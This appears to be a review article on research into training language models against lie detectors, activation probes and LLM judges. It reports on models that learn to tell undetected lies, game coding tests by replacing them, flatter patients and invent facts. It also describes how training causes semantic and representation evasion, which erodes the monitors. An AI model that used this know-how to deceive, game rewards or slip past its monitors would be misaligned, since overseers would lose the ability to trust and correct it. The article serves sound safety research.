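Cundy and Gleave used the original Llama model's activations both to label the training data and to test the trained models. For the test, they ran each trained model's reply through the original model and applied the probe to the original model's activations, so a low score had to come from the text. In the terms of the previous section, this is semantic evasion. The experiment cannot show representation evasion, because neither the labels nor the rewards depended on the trained model's activations. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a later study of training against deception detectors, treats altered activations as one of two distinct ways a model can evade them.

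In a small test on a single conversation, the probe gave scores above 0.999 to lies in casual English, Russian and verse, so it had learned more than the style of its training data. But a false answer that the researchers had worded to resemble truthful ones scored only 0.07. They also sampled three replies from a GRPO model: a direct lie, which scored 0.119, and an evasive falsehood and a partly true answer, which both scored below 0.001.

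The researchers tested whether changes in activations had affected the follow-up's results. For Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, they refitted the probe to the trained models' own activations and measured undetected deception again. The rates differed by no more than the variation between runs, so altered activations were probably not hiding additional lies. Refitting has a limit, however, because the new probe was fitted on the same kind of labelled replies as the old one, not on the lies that training had favoured. It therefore had no better chance of detecting those lies.

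Evasive wording can also mislead the judge. The original study asked GPT-4o to label each reply truthful or deceptive. The follow-up used stricter instructions that also covered misleading omissions. On 200 replies from a model trained with a probe of 70% recall, the judge classed 57.5% as deceptive under the original instructions and 74% under the stricter ones. A person who reviewed the 33 disagreements without seeing either verdict agreed with the stricter one in 28. For the untrained model, the gap was smaller (23.5% versus 30%). The original study may therefore have underestimated deception most in the models that had learned to evade the probe.

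### What a lower threshold could still catch

A lie can score below the threshold and still look less truthful to the probe than an honest reply. The model trained with a recall of 57% lied in 93% of its replies to 100 test prompts. Almost all of these lies scored below the labelling threshold, but many scored much higher than truthful replies to the same prompts. A lower threshold would have caught many of them but also produced more false positives. Training rewarded the model only for staying below the threshold, so it put little pressure on the model to lower its scores further.

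A developer could therefore label with one threshold and test the finished model with a lower one. However, a mostly truthful model can also have high scores. One DPO model, trained with a detector recall of 82%, had clearly raised scores although 85% of its replies were truthful, so a lower threshold would have flagged many honest replies. If scores rise after training, the developer should have people check a sample of the replies before drawing a conclusion.

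### The authors' advice, and how it held up

Cundy and Gleave recommend using a lie detector for labelling only if its recall is above 90% on relevant data. They also recommend training methods with less exploration, such as DPO, and strong regularisation towards a trusted, honest model. They advise monitoring the model with other detectors not used for labelling, to check whether it has adapted to the one that was.

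The follow-up supports the advice on recall. It tested five Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and six Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion, using a variant of GRPO. Higher recall again produced more honest models, although deception changed more gradually than in the original study. The researchers think this is most likely because they controlled KL divergence differently and trained the reward model more briefly. The follow-up did not test DPO, and it is not an independent replication because it came from the same organisation and used the same main dataset.

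The original study had found no clear effect of model size between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Over the wider range, larger models did better. With the probe's recall at 99%, the share of replies that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the smallest Llama to 14% for the largest, though the latter figure comes from a single run. Larger reference models lied less, which seems to explain the improvement, since larger reward models were no less favourable to missed lies. These tests used a demanding threshold of 0.999 for every model, so some of the "undetected" lies might have triggered a lower one. Even so, 99% recall during labelling did not come close to eliminating deception.

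High recall also causes more false alarms when the probe's training data differ from the data it labels. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* reports that, at 90% recall, a probe trained on DolusChat flagged 0.3% of honest replies for Llama and 1.9% for Qwen. Probes trained on a different deception dataset flagged 3.7% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen. The trained models were about as honest as before, but experts would have had to review a large share of the truthful replies. When researchers trained a probe on other models' writing and applied it to the 8-billion-parameter Llama's own, it flagged more than half of truthful replies at high recall.

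The reason to use a probe is to reduce the number of expert checks. Cundy and Gleave consider a dataset of 120,000 replies in which one in ten is a lie, and a probe with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. Experts would need to make 18,000 checks to find the probe's training examples and review the replies it flags. If they instead checked 18,000 replies at random, they would cover 15% of the dataset, and a lie would earn 2 − 3 × 0.15 = 1.55 on average, still more than the truth. Using the probe to choose which replies to check would lower that average to −0.4, provided the model did not learn which lies the probe misses.

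Another version, SOLiD-Defer, reduces expert checks further by automatically giving every flagged reply a reward of −1. In the main experiment at a recall of 80%, this would avoid 48,600 checks. But false positives now affect training, because truthful replies that are flagged also get −1. In the original study, one model trained this way at a recall of 95% became much more deceptive. The study suggests that the false positives may have helped the reward model learn how the probe behaved. The follow-up did not find this effect, even when the probe flagged about half of truthful replies.

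Both studies simplify real preference learning. The simulated labellers' preferences depended only on whether a reply was truthful and whether a lie was detected. Every comparison paired a truthful reply with a deceptive one, and the data had no measure of how useful a reply was. The background facts also revealed every lie, so a monitor that reads the whole conversation could find them without activations. According to the follow-up's summary, such a monitor would do better than a probe here. Neither study included reasoning models.

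The main results also concern lies much like those the researchers trained the probe on. The follow-up separately tested the probe on lies that models had told without being told to deceive. At its normal threshold, the probe flagged only 9% of these lies for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 2% for the 70-billion-parameter one. By the formula above, lies that the probe catches 9% of the time would earn 1.73 on average, so labelling with this probe would reward them more than the truth. Many of these lies were subtle omissions or euphemisms, and some disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful reply did, so the low detection rates may partly reflect disagreement over what counts as a lie.

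## What happens when reinforcement learning penalises flagged behaviour

In the labelling experiments, the probe read the original model's activations, so training could not reward a model for changing its own. Wong and colleagues studied a more direct arrangement, in which a probe reads the activations of the model being trained and each flagged answer earns a lower reward. They did 670 training runs on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. When they applied a monitor in the most obvious way, most runs still ended in reward hacking, and the probe came to score the same text lower than before.

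### Three tasks with loopholes

Wong and colleagues built three tasks with loopholes that the model finds by itself, whereas earlier studies had often prompted or fine-tuned a model to cheat before testing a remedy. In the coding task, a program earns 3 points for passing a set of tests and 0.5 for compiling, but a flaw lets the program replace the tests with its own. In the medical task, the model answers a patient who suggests a diagnosis that is wrong half the time. The model earns 1 point for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient who is wrong. In the third task, the model writes short biographies, and the reward counts detail twice as heavily as accuracy, so inventing facts raises the reward.

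The researchers repeated each set-up with ten random seeds, which mainly change the order of the training problems. They trained with GRPO for 400 steps (200 for the biographies), sampling 16 answers to each prompt. The KL penalty strength was 0.001, a hundredth of Cundy and Gleave's default. The model answered without writing reasoning first, so the monitors could use only the answer.

The main probe for the coding task was trained on four collections of lies, flattery and deliberate underperformance, none of which came from the task itself. It scores each token with a small neural network and gives the most relevant tokens the most weight. The second monitor was a judge, a much larger language model (Qwen3 235B) that read each answer and rated it for reward hacking from 0 to 10. Both had thresholds meant to flag 5% of harmless answers, and a flag subtracted 3 points from an answer's reward,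 as much as a correct solution added. Training used the flags only through this penalty and passed no gradient through the probe, so it never calculated which changes to the activations would lower the probe's score.

On stored answers to coding problems, the probe flagged 51% of hacks and 9.6% of the other answers, with an AUROC of 0.84. The judge flagged 67% of hacks and 3.5% of the others.

### Hacking first, altered activations later

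Wong and colleagues counted a coding run as a failure if hacks came to outnumber correct solutions or if the model stopped giving usable answers. Most runs with either monitor failed. The untrained model solved about 12% of the test problems. Models trained against the judge solved slightly more than that, models trained against the probe slightly fewer, and models trained without the loophole far more.

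Evasion explains only part of this, because the monitors missed enough hacks at the start to make hacking worthwhile. By an incentive calculation like the previous section's, a hack would earn about 1.97 points on average under the probe. An honest attempt would earn 1.26, since about 35% of them succeeded when hacking took off. Under the judge, the averages were almost equal, at 1.48 for a hack and 1.45 for an honest attempt.

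Training then weakened the probe further, in two stages. In every run with a probe penalty, semantic evasion came first, meaning that the hacks that spread were ones the probe would also have missed on the original model's activations. Representation evasion, in which the activations themselves changed, followed only after hacking had become the dominant behaviour. The probe's scores drifted by an average of −0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval −0.37 to −0.12). With the threshold at 0.48, a drop of that size turns a flag at 0.65 into a miss at 0.41. Someone who examined only the finished model might conclude that the altered activations had made the hacking possible, although it was already widespread before they appeared.

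This change in the activations is surprising. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) splits the gradient of a probe penalty into two parts. One makes flagged answers less probable, and the other lowers the score of a given answer. A penalty that passes no gradient through the probe has only the first part. Scores for the same text can still move, because any change to the weights also changes the activations, but this alone doesn't explain why they should move in the direction that avoids penalties. Wong and colleagues demonstrate the effect but don't identify its mechanism.

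Two comparisons suggest that the penalty caused the drift. Drift was largest at layer 22 of the model's 36, the layer the probe read. It was smaller at layer 18, while probes fitted to the same data showed none at layer 9 and a slight rise in scores at layers 27 and 35. When the researchers used the probe to discard answers instead of penalising them, models still learned to hack but no drift appeared. Because those runs also had the same task and length, they come close to the control needed to show representation evasion. The layer comparison also suggests that held-out probes at distant layers could be useful, although they could still miss hacks that spread through semantic evasion.

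### Random errors and predictable ones

Wong and colleagues made artificial monitors from the true labels to separate the effect of a monitor's error rate from the effect of any pattern in its errors. They reversed a random 10%, 30% or 50% of the labels, which gave monitors that were 90%, 70% or 50% accurate and whose errors followed no pattern. The 90% and 70% versions suppressed hacking and preserved what the model learned about coding at least as well as the real probe and judge did. The real monitors were 76% and 86% accurate on stored answers.

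Accuracy is an awkward basis for this comparison because it mixes recall with false alarms. The 90% monitor caught 90% of hacks, far more than the probe or the judge, which alone could explain its success. The 70% monitor is a better test because its recall was about the same as the judge's. It flagged 30% of honest answers, compared with the judge's 3.5%, yet did no worse. As in the lie-detector study, the outcome seems to depend on whether the misses are predictable.

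The judge's errors did have a pattern. During training, the model increasingly presented its hacks in ways that made them look legitimate, while the code still bypassed the tests. These hacks also got past judges not used in training, which weakens the case for relying on a second monitor of the same kind. In three runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and that of three other language models fell by 30% to 34%, though with wide margins of error.

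Testing judges before training did not show which would remain effective during it. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B had almost the same recall and false positive rate on stored answers, but models trained against GLM 5.1, the more capable of the two, solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before giving its rating made Qwen3 235B more accurate by the end of training and GLM 5.1 less accurate.

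### Probes fitted to the task itself

A developer who has already caught a model hacking can train a probe on those hacks. Wong and colleagues did this with answers from three unmonitored coding runs, and the in-domain probe had an AUROC of 0.983 and a recall of 92%. They then repeated the three runs with the same seeds, using this probe as a penalty, and added seven runs with new seeds. None of the three repeated runs hacked, and their average drift was 0.0. The probe also suppressed hacking in the runs with new seeds, but their drift was −0.32, at least as large as with the ordinary probe.

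Wong and colleagues infer that a probe has to match a particular run very closely to avoid being evaded. The contrast is hard to explain because the seeds mostly change the order of the problems, and one side of it rests on only three runs. The result on new seeds is more relevant, since few developers could afford a complete unmonitored run just to fit a probe for a repeat of that run. It shows that a penalty can prevent hacking and still change how the probe reads the model.

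One run with the ordinary probe at a lower threshold showed the harm such a change can do. The model never started hacking, so its outputs revealed no problem. Early in the run, the probe wrongly flagged about 60% of the answers, and each false alarm carried a 3-point penalty. Over 400 steps, the probe's scores fell by 0.2 and the flags almost disappeared. This made the probe more accurate on the answers the model was then writing. But on a stored collection of real hacks, its recall fell from 89% to 48%, so it would have missed about half of any similar hacks later. Only replaying stored examples exposed this problem. Both recall figures use the same threshold, and a new threshold might have restored some of the lost recall.

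### How heavily to penalise

To find out how much pressure a monitor should exert, Wong and colleagues varied the probe's threshold, the size of the penalty and the way they applied it. They measured the pressure by what they call monitor reward dominance, averaged over the first 20 steps, before hacking emerges:

dominance = |penalty| / (|reward for format| + |reward for correctness|)

What the probe flagged depended heavily on the threshold. The researchers had set the threshold on the probe's own validation data, but the false positive rate on coding answers was quite different from the rate on that data.

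| Intended false positive rate | Hacks flagged | Other coding answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 51% | 9.6% |
| 10% | 88% | 39.7% |

Light or infrequent penalties did not reduce hacking. The model had no need to evade the monitor, because hacking was still rewarded on balance despite an occasional penalty. Across configurations, greater dominance correlated with fewer failed runs (−0.65) and, much more weakly, with more drift (magnitude 0.24).

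Very heavy penalties could ruin training. In one version, the penalty was proportional to the probe's score, so nearly every answer lost some reward. At double the usual weight, 40% of these runs collapsed into answers that made no attempt at the problem. This can happen because GRPO compares answers within a group. Suppose 15 wrong answers each have a probe score of 0.5 and earn 0.5 − 6 × 0.5 = −2.5 points. A trivial program that doesn't solve the problem has a score near 0 and keeps its 0.5 points for compiling. It is then the best answer in its group, so training makes it more likely. In the runs that collapsed under a probe penalty, drift averaged −0.62.

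A developer can instead screen out flagged answers, excluding them from the reward calculation so that training neither encourages nor discourages them. With the probe, screening eliminated drift, perhaps because the update never pushes the model away from answers with high probe scores. But hacks that the probe missed still earned the full reward and became more common. Screening with the judge brought no benefit.

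Screening failed in four of ten runs even when the researchers used the true labels to remove every hack. They had defined a hack as an answer that replaces the tests and does not solve the problem. Answers that replaced the tests but also solved the problem stayed in the data and earned full marks, so training continued to reinforce replacing tests. Unlike a penalty, screening does not discourage the behaviour it removes. Fel and colleagues found a similar weakness in a different task, where filtering out the hacks prevented cheating in only one of three runs.

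### Easier problems and better designs

Honest attempts at hard problems seldom earn much reward, which makes loopholes more attractive. The untrained model solved an average of 20% of the standard coding problems, so Wong and colleagues assembled an equally large set of easier ones, of which it solved 49%. Without a monitor, every run on the standard set ended in hacking, compared with 60% of runs on the easier set. On the easier set, hacking also began about 70 steps later on average, and models that still hacked ended about 4 percentage points better at coding. Extending the runs on the easier set from 400 to 800 steps changed almost nothing, so the easier problems had prevented some hacking rather than just delaying it.

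The researchers then tried to apply these lessons to the medical and biography tasks. They lowered the thresholds to catch more hacks and replaced some hard problems with easier ones. With probe monitors they also switched from penalties to screening, and with judge monitors they switched to a more capable model.

In the medical task, the original probe penalty had not reduced flattery of the patient. The new design reduced it by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of models trained without the loophole, but lowered performance by 1.2 points. The improved judge reduced flattery by 23.2 points without lowering performance. The medical probe was a poor classifier, with an AUROC of 0.65. At its new threshold, it flagged 75% of flattering answers and 48% of the others, all of which were discarded. A comparison run that discarded the same number of answers at random would help show how much the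 probe itself contributed.

Hacking in the biographies was harder to reduce with a probe. The improved design reduced it by only 9 points, and easier subjects and screening made the design slightly less effective. The probe had caught 68% of hacks in stored data but only about 30% of those that emerged during training. The improved judge eliminated hacking, a reduction of 86.2 points. Even so, only 32% of the facts in the resulting biographies passed a check against Wikipedia, compared with 11% after unmonitored training and 49% after training without the loophole.

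In an earlier abstract, Wong and colleagues reported that the improved designs cut hacking from 70–100% to 0%. In the November version, they claim only that some of these designs returned hacking to its level before training, which fits the biography results better. They also state that no method fully removed hacking without affecting performance.

### Why an earlier study looked more encouraging

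The same three researchers published *Steering RL Training*, a first study of the coding task, in December 2025. A probe penalty nearly eliminated hacking, with at most three hacks in each of its three runs. The table compares this probe with the two coding probes from 2026.

| | December 2025 | November 2026, main probe | November 2026, in-domain probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's training data | Hacks of the same and similar loopholes | Lies, flattery and deliberate underperformance | Hacks from three unmonitored runs |
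| Type of probe | Linear, layer 34 | Attention-based, layer 22 | Attention-based, layer 22 |
| Seeds | 3 | 10 | 3 repeated, 7 new |
| Training steps | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| Hacking under a penalty | None of 3 runs | Most runs | None of the 3 repeated runs; suppressed on new seeds |
| Average drift | Not reported | −0.24 | 0.0 on repeated seeds, −0.32 on new ones |

The results most likely differ because of the probes' training data. The 2025 probe and the in-domain probe of 2026 were both trained on hacks of the coding task itself, and both suppressed hacking. The 2026 study also found that a probe trained on other kinds of deception usually fails when used as a penalty, and that a successful probe can drift.

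The small number of runs could also have made the first results look more reliable than they were. If each run had a 60% chance of hacking, three clean runs in a row would occur about 6% of the time. Training length probably matters less, since both forms of evasion appeared within the first 200 steps in the later study. However, slower failures could have gone unnoticed in the earlier one.

Some of the first study's comparisons changed with more runs. In 2025, the real probe, which was about 80% accurate during training, did better than a simulated monitor that was 90% accurate and made random errors. One of three runs with the simulated monitor hacked. *Steering RL Training* suggested that the probe might be detecting early signs of hacking. The later study instead found an advantage for random errors, although its main probe had different training data. Screening already looked less dependable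 than penalties in 2025, when one of three screened runs hacked with the probe and two of three with a judge. The post warned that a single run would often have led to the wrong conclusion, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an intermediate version of the work with two tasks, again stressed the variability between runs.

### From a small model to frontier systems

A simple numerical penalty produced drift in Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, so developers of the most capable models can't assume that withholding gradients will protect a probe. The experiments don't show how often drift or hacking would occur in those models. A larger model might find subtler loopholes, but it would also solve more problems honestly, which reduced hacking in these experiments.

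Written reasoning could also help the monitor or help the model evade it. It gives the monitor more text and activations to examine, and the model may openly write that it plans to cheat. But penalties could teach the model to leave such statements out. Wong and colleagues switched reasoning off, so they did not test this. Their tasks also had a single known loophole and an automatic way to recognise hacks, whereas developers of frontier models often have neither.

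Two experiments with somewhat larger models had more encouraging results. Fel and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B number puzzles and a file containing the target number, which they told it not to open. Ordinary training raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. With a probe penalty that passed no gradient, the share fell almost to zero in about the same time, and by the end the model solved at least 96% of the puzzles honestly. On stored examples, the original probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to between 0.87 and 0.90, while a refitted probe scored 0.97 to 0.98. The penalty therefore made the frozen probe less reliable but did not remove the information a probe could use to detect the behaviour.

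In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on a coding task with several loopholes. They penalised each flagged token, and an answer with at least 20 strongly flagged tokens also lost its reward for passing the tests. They tried a linear probe and a more elaborate monitor that follows how activations develop over a text. With either monitor, hacking stayed near zero for 720 steps in all three runs, and the models passed more tests honestly than models trained without a monitor. Afterwards, both frozen monitors still flagged nearly all of a stored set of hacks.

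This experiment may have succeeded because of several features other than the model's size. Its KL penalty was 20 times as strong as Wong and colleagues', and it penalised individual tokens, so the training signal identified which part of an answer was at fault. The monitors were also trained on synthetic examples of the exact exploits that the model's instructions described and prohibited. A developer who doesn't yet know how a frontier model will cheat couldn't prepare such examples, and would have to rely on something closer to Wong and colleagues' main probe, which was trained on other kinds of deception.

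## Training methods meant to keep the monitor working

A developer can choose how a probe's score enters training, even without examples of the exploits a model will find. The score affects the model most directly when gradients pass through the probe. It has a less direct effect when it only changes a reply's reward, as in Wong and colleagues' experiments, or is used to pick the replies the model learns from. A developer can also compute the score from a separate, frozen copy of the model, so that the trained model influences the score only through the text it writes.

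### Passing gradients through the probe

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried the direct method on Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model that had had no alignment training. They fine-tuned it on 10,000 toxic online comments, hoping that it would learn from the comments without becoming more toxic itself. To the usual loss for imitating text, L_LM, they added a penalty from a frozen probe:

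L = L_LM + λ · p_probe

Here p_probe is the probe's estimate of the probability that a text is toxic, based on the average activation h over its tokens, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a linear probe, p = σ(w·h + b), and a small change in h affects p according to

∂p/∂h = p(1 − p) · w.

The quickest way to lower the penalty is therefore to move the activation in the direction opposite to the probe's weights, w, whether or not the model becomes less toxic. In this experiment, the text came from the dataset, so the model could lower the penalty only by representing the same comments differently, not by writing milder ones.

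The penalty had little effect. On 100 test prompts, the share of toxic replies rose from 22% to 38% after ordinary fine-tuning and to 35% with the penalty. After training with the penalty, the probe used in training had an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 after ordinary fine-tuning, and a refitted probe reached 0.973. Wehner and Fritz think training mostly lowered all the scores together, in which case a lower threshold would restore much of the accuracy.

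Stronger training pressure damaged the probe far more in the number-puzzle experiment by Fel and colleagues, where a model could cheat by opening a forbidden file. Penalties that did not send gradients through the probe left the original probe's balanced accuracy at 0.87 to 0.90. When gradients did pass through it, its accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57, close to guessing, within 150 updates. The model stopped cheating in both cases, so its behaviour did not reveal that the probe had failed. A refitted linear probe still reached 0.97 to 0.98.

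In another experiment, the same researchers isolated the effect of the gradient. They trained two models to be less harmful using a loss that depended only on the text, then repeated the training with an added loss that passed gradients through the original harmfulness probe. The added loss lowered that probe's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.67 on Mistral 7B and from 0.84 to 0.74 on Llama 3 8B. They ran each setting only once, but the two results agree with each other and with the puzzle experiment.

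### Choosing preference pairs with a probe

Wehner and Fritz also used probes to prepare data for DPO. The original model generated five replies to each of 10,000 prompts, and a probe scored its activations on each reply for toxicity. The reply with the lowest score became the preferred one and the reply with the highest the rejected one.

For comparison, they trained a model on pairs chosen by a text classifier. After training, they tested both held-out and refitted probes.

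| What chose the pairs | Toxic replies | Held-out probes, AUROC | Refitted probes, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes, averaged | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Toxicity started at 23%, and all three methods reduced it. The classifier's small lead may be partly due to the test, which used the same classifier to label replies as toxic.

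Surprisingly, probes worked better after probe-based training than after training without probes. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference learning encourages the model to keep the features that separate preferred from rejected replies. This is speculative, since DPO trains the model only on the text of the replies, regardless of how the developer chose them.

The figure of 0.770 is also odd because a probe refitted to the trained model should do at least as well as an old linear probe if it has enough examples, and the old ones reached 0.866. A shortage of toxic replies could explain the lower figure. If the new probes used 500 replies, as the original ones did, only about 55 would have been toxic. The study used one small model and one random seed, and its authors call the results noisy.

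Fel and colleagues found no such damage when they ran DPO on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with preference pairs chosen by a text-based judge of harmfulness. They tested the original probe on stored answers, which avoids the shortage of bad examples. Its AUROC was 0.86 and 0.87 after training, compared with 0.87 before. Training on text judgements therefore doesn't generally ruin probes, and choosing pairs with a probe may have less of an advantage than Wehner and Fritz's table suggests.

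If a probe scores the replies only once, before training, the model can't affect those scores by changing its activations. The model can still learn the probe's mistakes. For example, if the probe gives a low score to a politely worded insult, that insult can become the preferred reply.

### Scoring the text with a frozen copy

Reinforcement learning produces new replies throughout training, so a developer can't score them all in advance. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, solved this by running each new reply through a frozen copy of the original model and applying the probe to the copy's activations. If y is a reply, h₀(y) the frozen copy's activations and s the probe's score, then

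reward from the probe = s(h₀(y)).

This formula does not include the trained model's own activations. Two models that wrote the same replies with the same probabilities would get the same average reward, however much their activations differed, so the reward does not favour representation evasion. It can still favour semantic evasion, because a bad reply gets a high reward whenever the probe misclassifies the frozen copy's activations. Cundy and Gleave's probe also read the original model's activations, and their models learned to tell the lies it missed. Freezing the copy also doesn't stop ordinary drift in the trained model.

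Prasad and colleagues used the method to reduce hallucinations, or false statements of fact, in Gemma 3 12B. One probe finds the factual claims in a text and another estimates whether each is false. The model then maintains, retracts or corrects any claim that the second probe flags. Two more probes, which read the frozen copy's activations, score the retractions and corrections. To discourage replies that score well on a probe but are useless, the researchers multiplied these scores by ratings for clarity and relevance.

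The full system cut hallucinations by 58%, but the trained model by itself hallucinated only 10% less. Another 35 percentage points came from placing corrections in the text as the model wrote, which made later errors less likely, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. These figures include choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction. *Features as Rewards*, a post by Goodfire, the company that did the research, reports that inserting corrections from the untrained model prevented about 25% of hallucinations through the same effect on later text. The trained model made about as many factual claims as before (63.4 per reply, compared with 63.6), so its improvement didn't come from saying less.

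After training, the researchers used the reward probes to pick the best of 32 corrections, once from the frozen copy's activations and once from the trained model's. The success rates were almost identical, so the probes still ranked corrections well on the trained model. This was a single run, and it tested ranking, which can stay accurate even when a fixed threshold no longer works. The reward did not use the probes that detected false claims. On the trained model, those probes caught 56% to 61% of hallucinations, and 85% to 88% of their flags were correct.

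The evidence for the method is weaker than the headline figure suggests. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model with access to web search, labelled the data for the probes and graded the final results, so its mistakes could affect both. Training lasted only 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues say more optimisation might lead to evasion.

Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer. It promotes "intentional design", the use of interpretability tools to control what a model learns, and in July 2026 it announced a private test version of Silico, a platform for training models. Fel and colleagues also work at Goodfire. Their paper reports several failures of probe-based training, but replication by researchers with no stake in the method would be more convincing.

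It is unclear how much the frozen copy contributes. In Fel and colleagues' puzzle experiment, the original probe was about as accurate after training with a frozen copy as after training with a penalty based on the current model's activations. Avoiding the gradient seems to have mattered more. But Wong and colleagues found substantial drift under penalties without gradients, so using a frozen copy to remove any reward for that drift is a sensible precaution. The main drawback is an extra pass through a second model for every reply.

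### Updating the probe during training

Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, returned to passing gradients through the probe, but kept updating the probe as the model changed. For harmfulness, they started with versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B that comply with harmful requests, and fitted a probe to 750 harmful and 750 harmless replies. They then repeated four steps:

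1. The model writes replies to eight harmful and eight harmless prompts.
2. The probe gives every token of these replies a score, z, where a positive score indicates harm.
3. Gradients pass through the probe and change the model so that the scores fall.
4. The probe trains further on the original labelled replies, using the changed model's activations.

In the third step, with a single probe, training minimises

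L = average of max(0, 1 + z) over all tokens + β · KL.

The first term pushes a token's score down until it reaches −1. For example, scores of 2, −0.4 and −1.5 contribute 3, 0.6 and 0, which average 1.2. The KL term discourages changes in the model's answers to ordinary requests.

With a frozen probe, the penalty fell to zero while the models' average harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probe's scores for harmful and harmless replies had both fallen to the harmless side of its boundary. With a continuously updated probe, the models became much less harmful. The probe's weights turned by up to about 90° from their starting direction, so the last version could measure something almost unrelated to what the first measured. Discarding the probe and fitting a new one after every update worked about as well.

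The method also made Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, more honest. On 100 prompts that pressed it to contradict its own beliefs, its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with a group of linear probes. Its replies stayed coherent, and it challenged false premises more often.

Libon and colleagues conclude that the method preserves monitoring, because linear probes fitted from scratch still worked. Their best-layer AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the starting models, and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99. But although updating the probe made the training change the model's behaviour, it was not needed to keep information about harmfulness readable, because new probes worked equally well after training against a frozen probe.

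When Fel and colleagues ran this kind of training, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether or not they refitted the probe during training. Changing the threshold cannot raise AUROC, so a developer would have to replace the original probe. The table gives their results for Mistral 7B on test prompts that were not used to choose which version of each model to report.

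| Training signal | Harmfulness of replies | Safe requests answered | Original probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.73 | 91% | 0.87 |
| Preference pairs chosen by a text judge | 0.38 | 91% | 0.86 |
| Gradients through an updated probe | 0.21 | 91% | 0.64 |
| Reward from the current model's activations | 0.01 | 72% | 0.84 |
| Reward from a frozen copy's activations | 0.01 | 67% | 0.84 |

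The rewards in the last two rows passed no gradient through the activations. They reduced harm most and kept the original probe working, but the models also refused many more safe requests. With longer training, replies turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals, which the probe scored as harmless. The frozen copy kept the reward independent of the trained model's activations, but the model still found useless text that scored well.

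As in Tsatsos's tests, rotation alone did not break the probe. Under the frozen-copy reward, the direction between the average harmful and harmless activations rotated by about 50° on Mistral, but the original probe's AUROC stayed at 0.84.

Libon and colleagues' models almost never refused harmful requests outright. Instead, they often reinterpreted the request or produced broken text, especially Mistral. In one case, a model answered a question about bombs with a chicken recipe. Such replies lower the harmfulness score, but a developer would not want to release a model that writes them.

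The probe updates also used the same labelled replies throughout, so the probe could follow changes in how the model represented old examples of harm but was not trained on new kinds of harm that the model might learn. The runs were short, at 50 updates for harmfulness and 30 for honesty. The attacks used to test the finished models were not designed to defeat probe-based training.

### The dispute over training on interpretability tools

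Whether developers should use such methods is controversial. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, warned: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". He argued that developers need those tools to find out when a model is misbehaving and that training on them teaches the model to defeat them, so developers should train only on a model's final outputs.

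Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes both warnings and agrees with them for language models. He defends only a different, brain-like design, in which the reward never directly changes the part of the system that the monitor reads. He soon added a correction that if this system happened to find a form of deception the monitor missed, the reward would make it repeat that deception more often, a weakness the frozen-copy method shares.

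Neel Nanda, a co-author of the reward-hacking study by Wong and colleagues, argued in February 2026 that research on using activations in training is reasonable. Libon and colleagues agree with him that more experiments are needed on both the benefits and the risks to interpretability tools. Defenders point out that all training relies on imperfect measures, including human ratings of outputs, and that a model may find it easier to behave well than to evade a good probe. Critics worry that companies will adopt any method that appears to remove bad behaviour, without first showing that the method hasn't just hidden the behaviour.

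Evasion isn't inevitable. Suppose half of a model's replies are bad, and a probe flags 90% of these and none of the good ones. Of every 100 replies, 55 go unflagged, and only five of those are bad. If all unflagged replies earn the same reward, training mostly reinforces good behaviour. But if the five bad replies earn more, repeated training can make them common, as happened with lies in Cundy and Gleave's study and with loopholes in Wong and colleagues' study. Prasad and colleagues may have had an easier task because a model can often earn a good reward by honestly retracting a doubtful claim.

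The experiments support the objection most clearly for the original probe when gradients pass through it. Newly fitted linear probes usually recovered the information, so the experiments do not support the broader claim that such training destroys every way of reading the model. But refitting needs labelled examples, which are harder to get for deception than for toxic or harmful text.

Even some supporters of this research, including Nanda, worry about repeatedly refitting the probe during training. Training against a frozen probe only favours moving information away from that probe's direction, whereas refitting the probe to find the information again could favour storing it in a form that no linear probe can read.

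A small example shows one form this could take. Let u be +1 for harmful text and −1 for harmless text, and let c be an unrelated feature that is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Suppose a layer stores c and the product u·c, but not u itself. Both stored numbers average zero for both harmful and harmless text, so the best linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5. A later layer can still recover u by multiplying the two numbers, because c × (u·c) = u.

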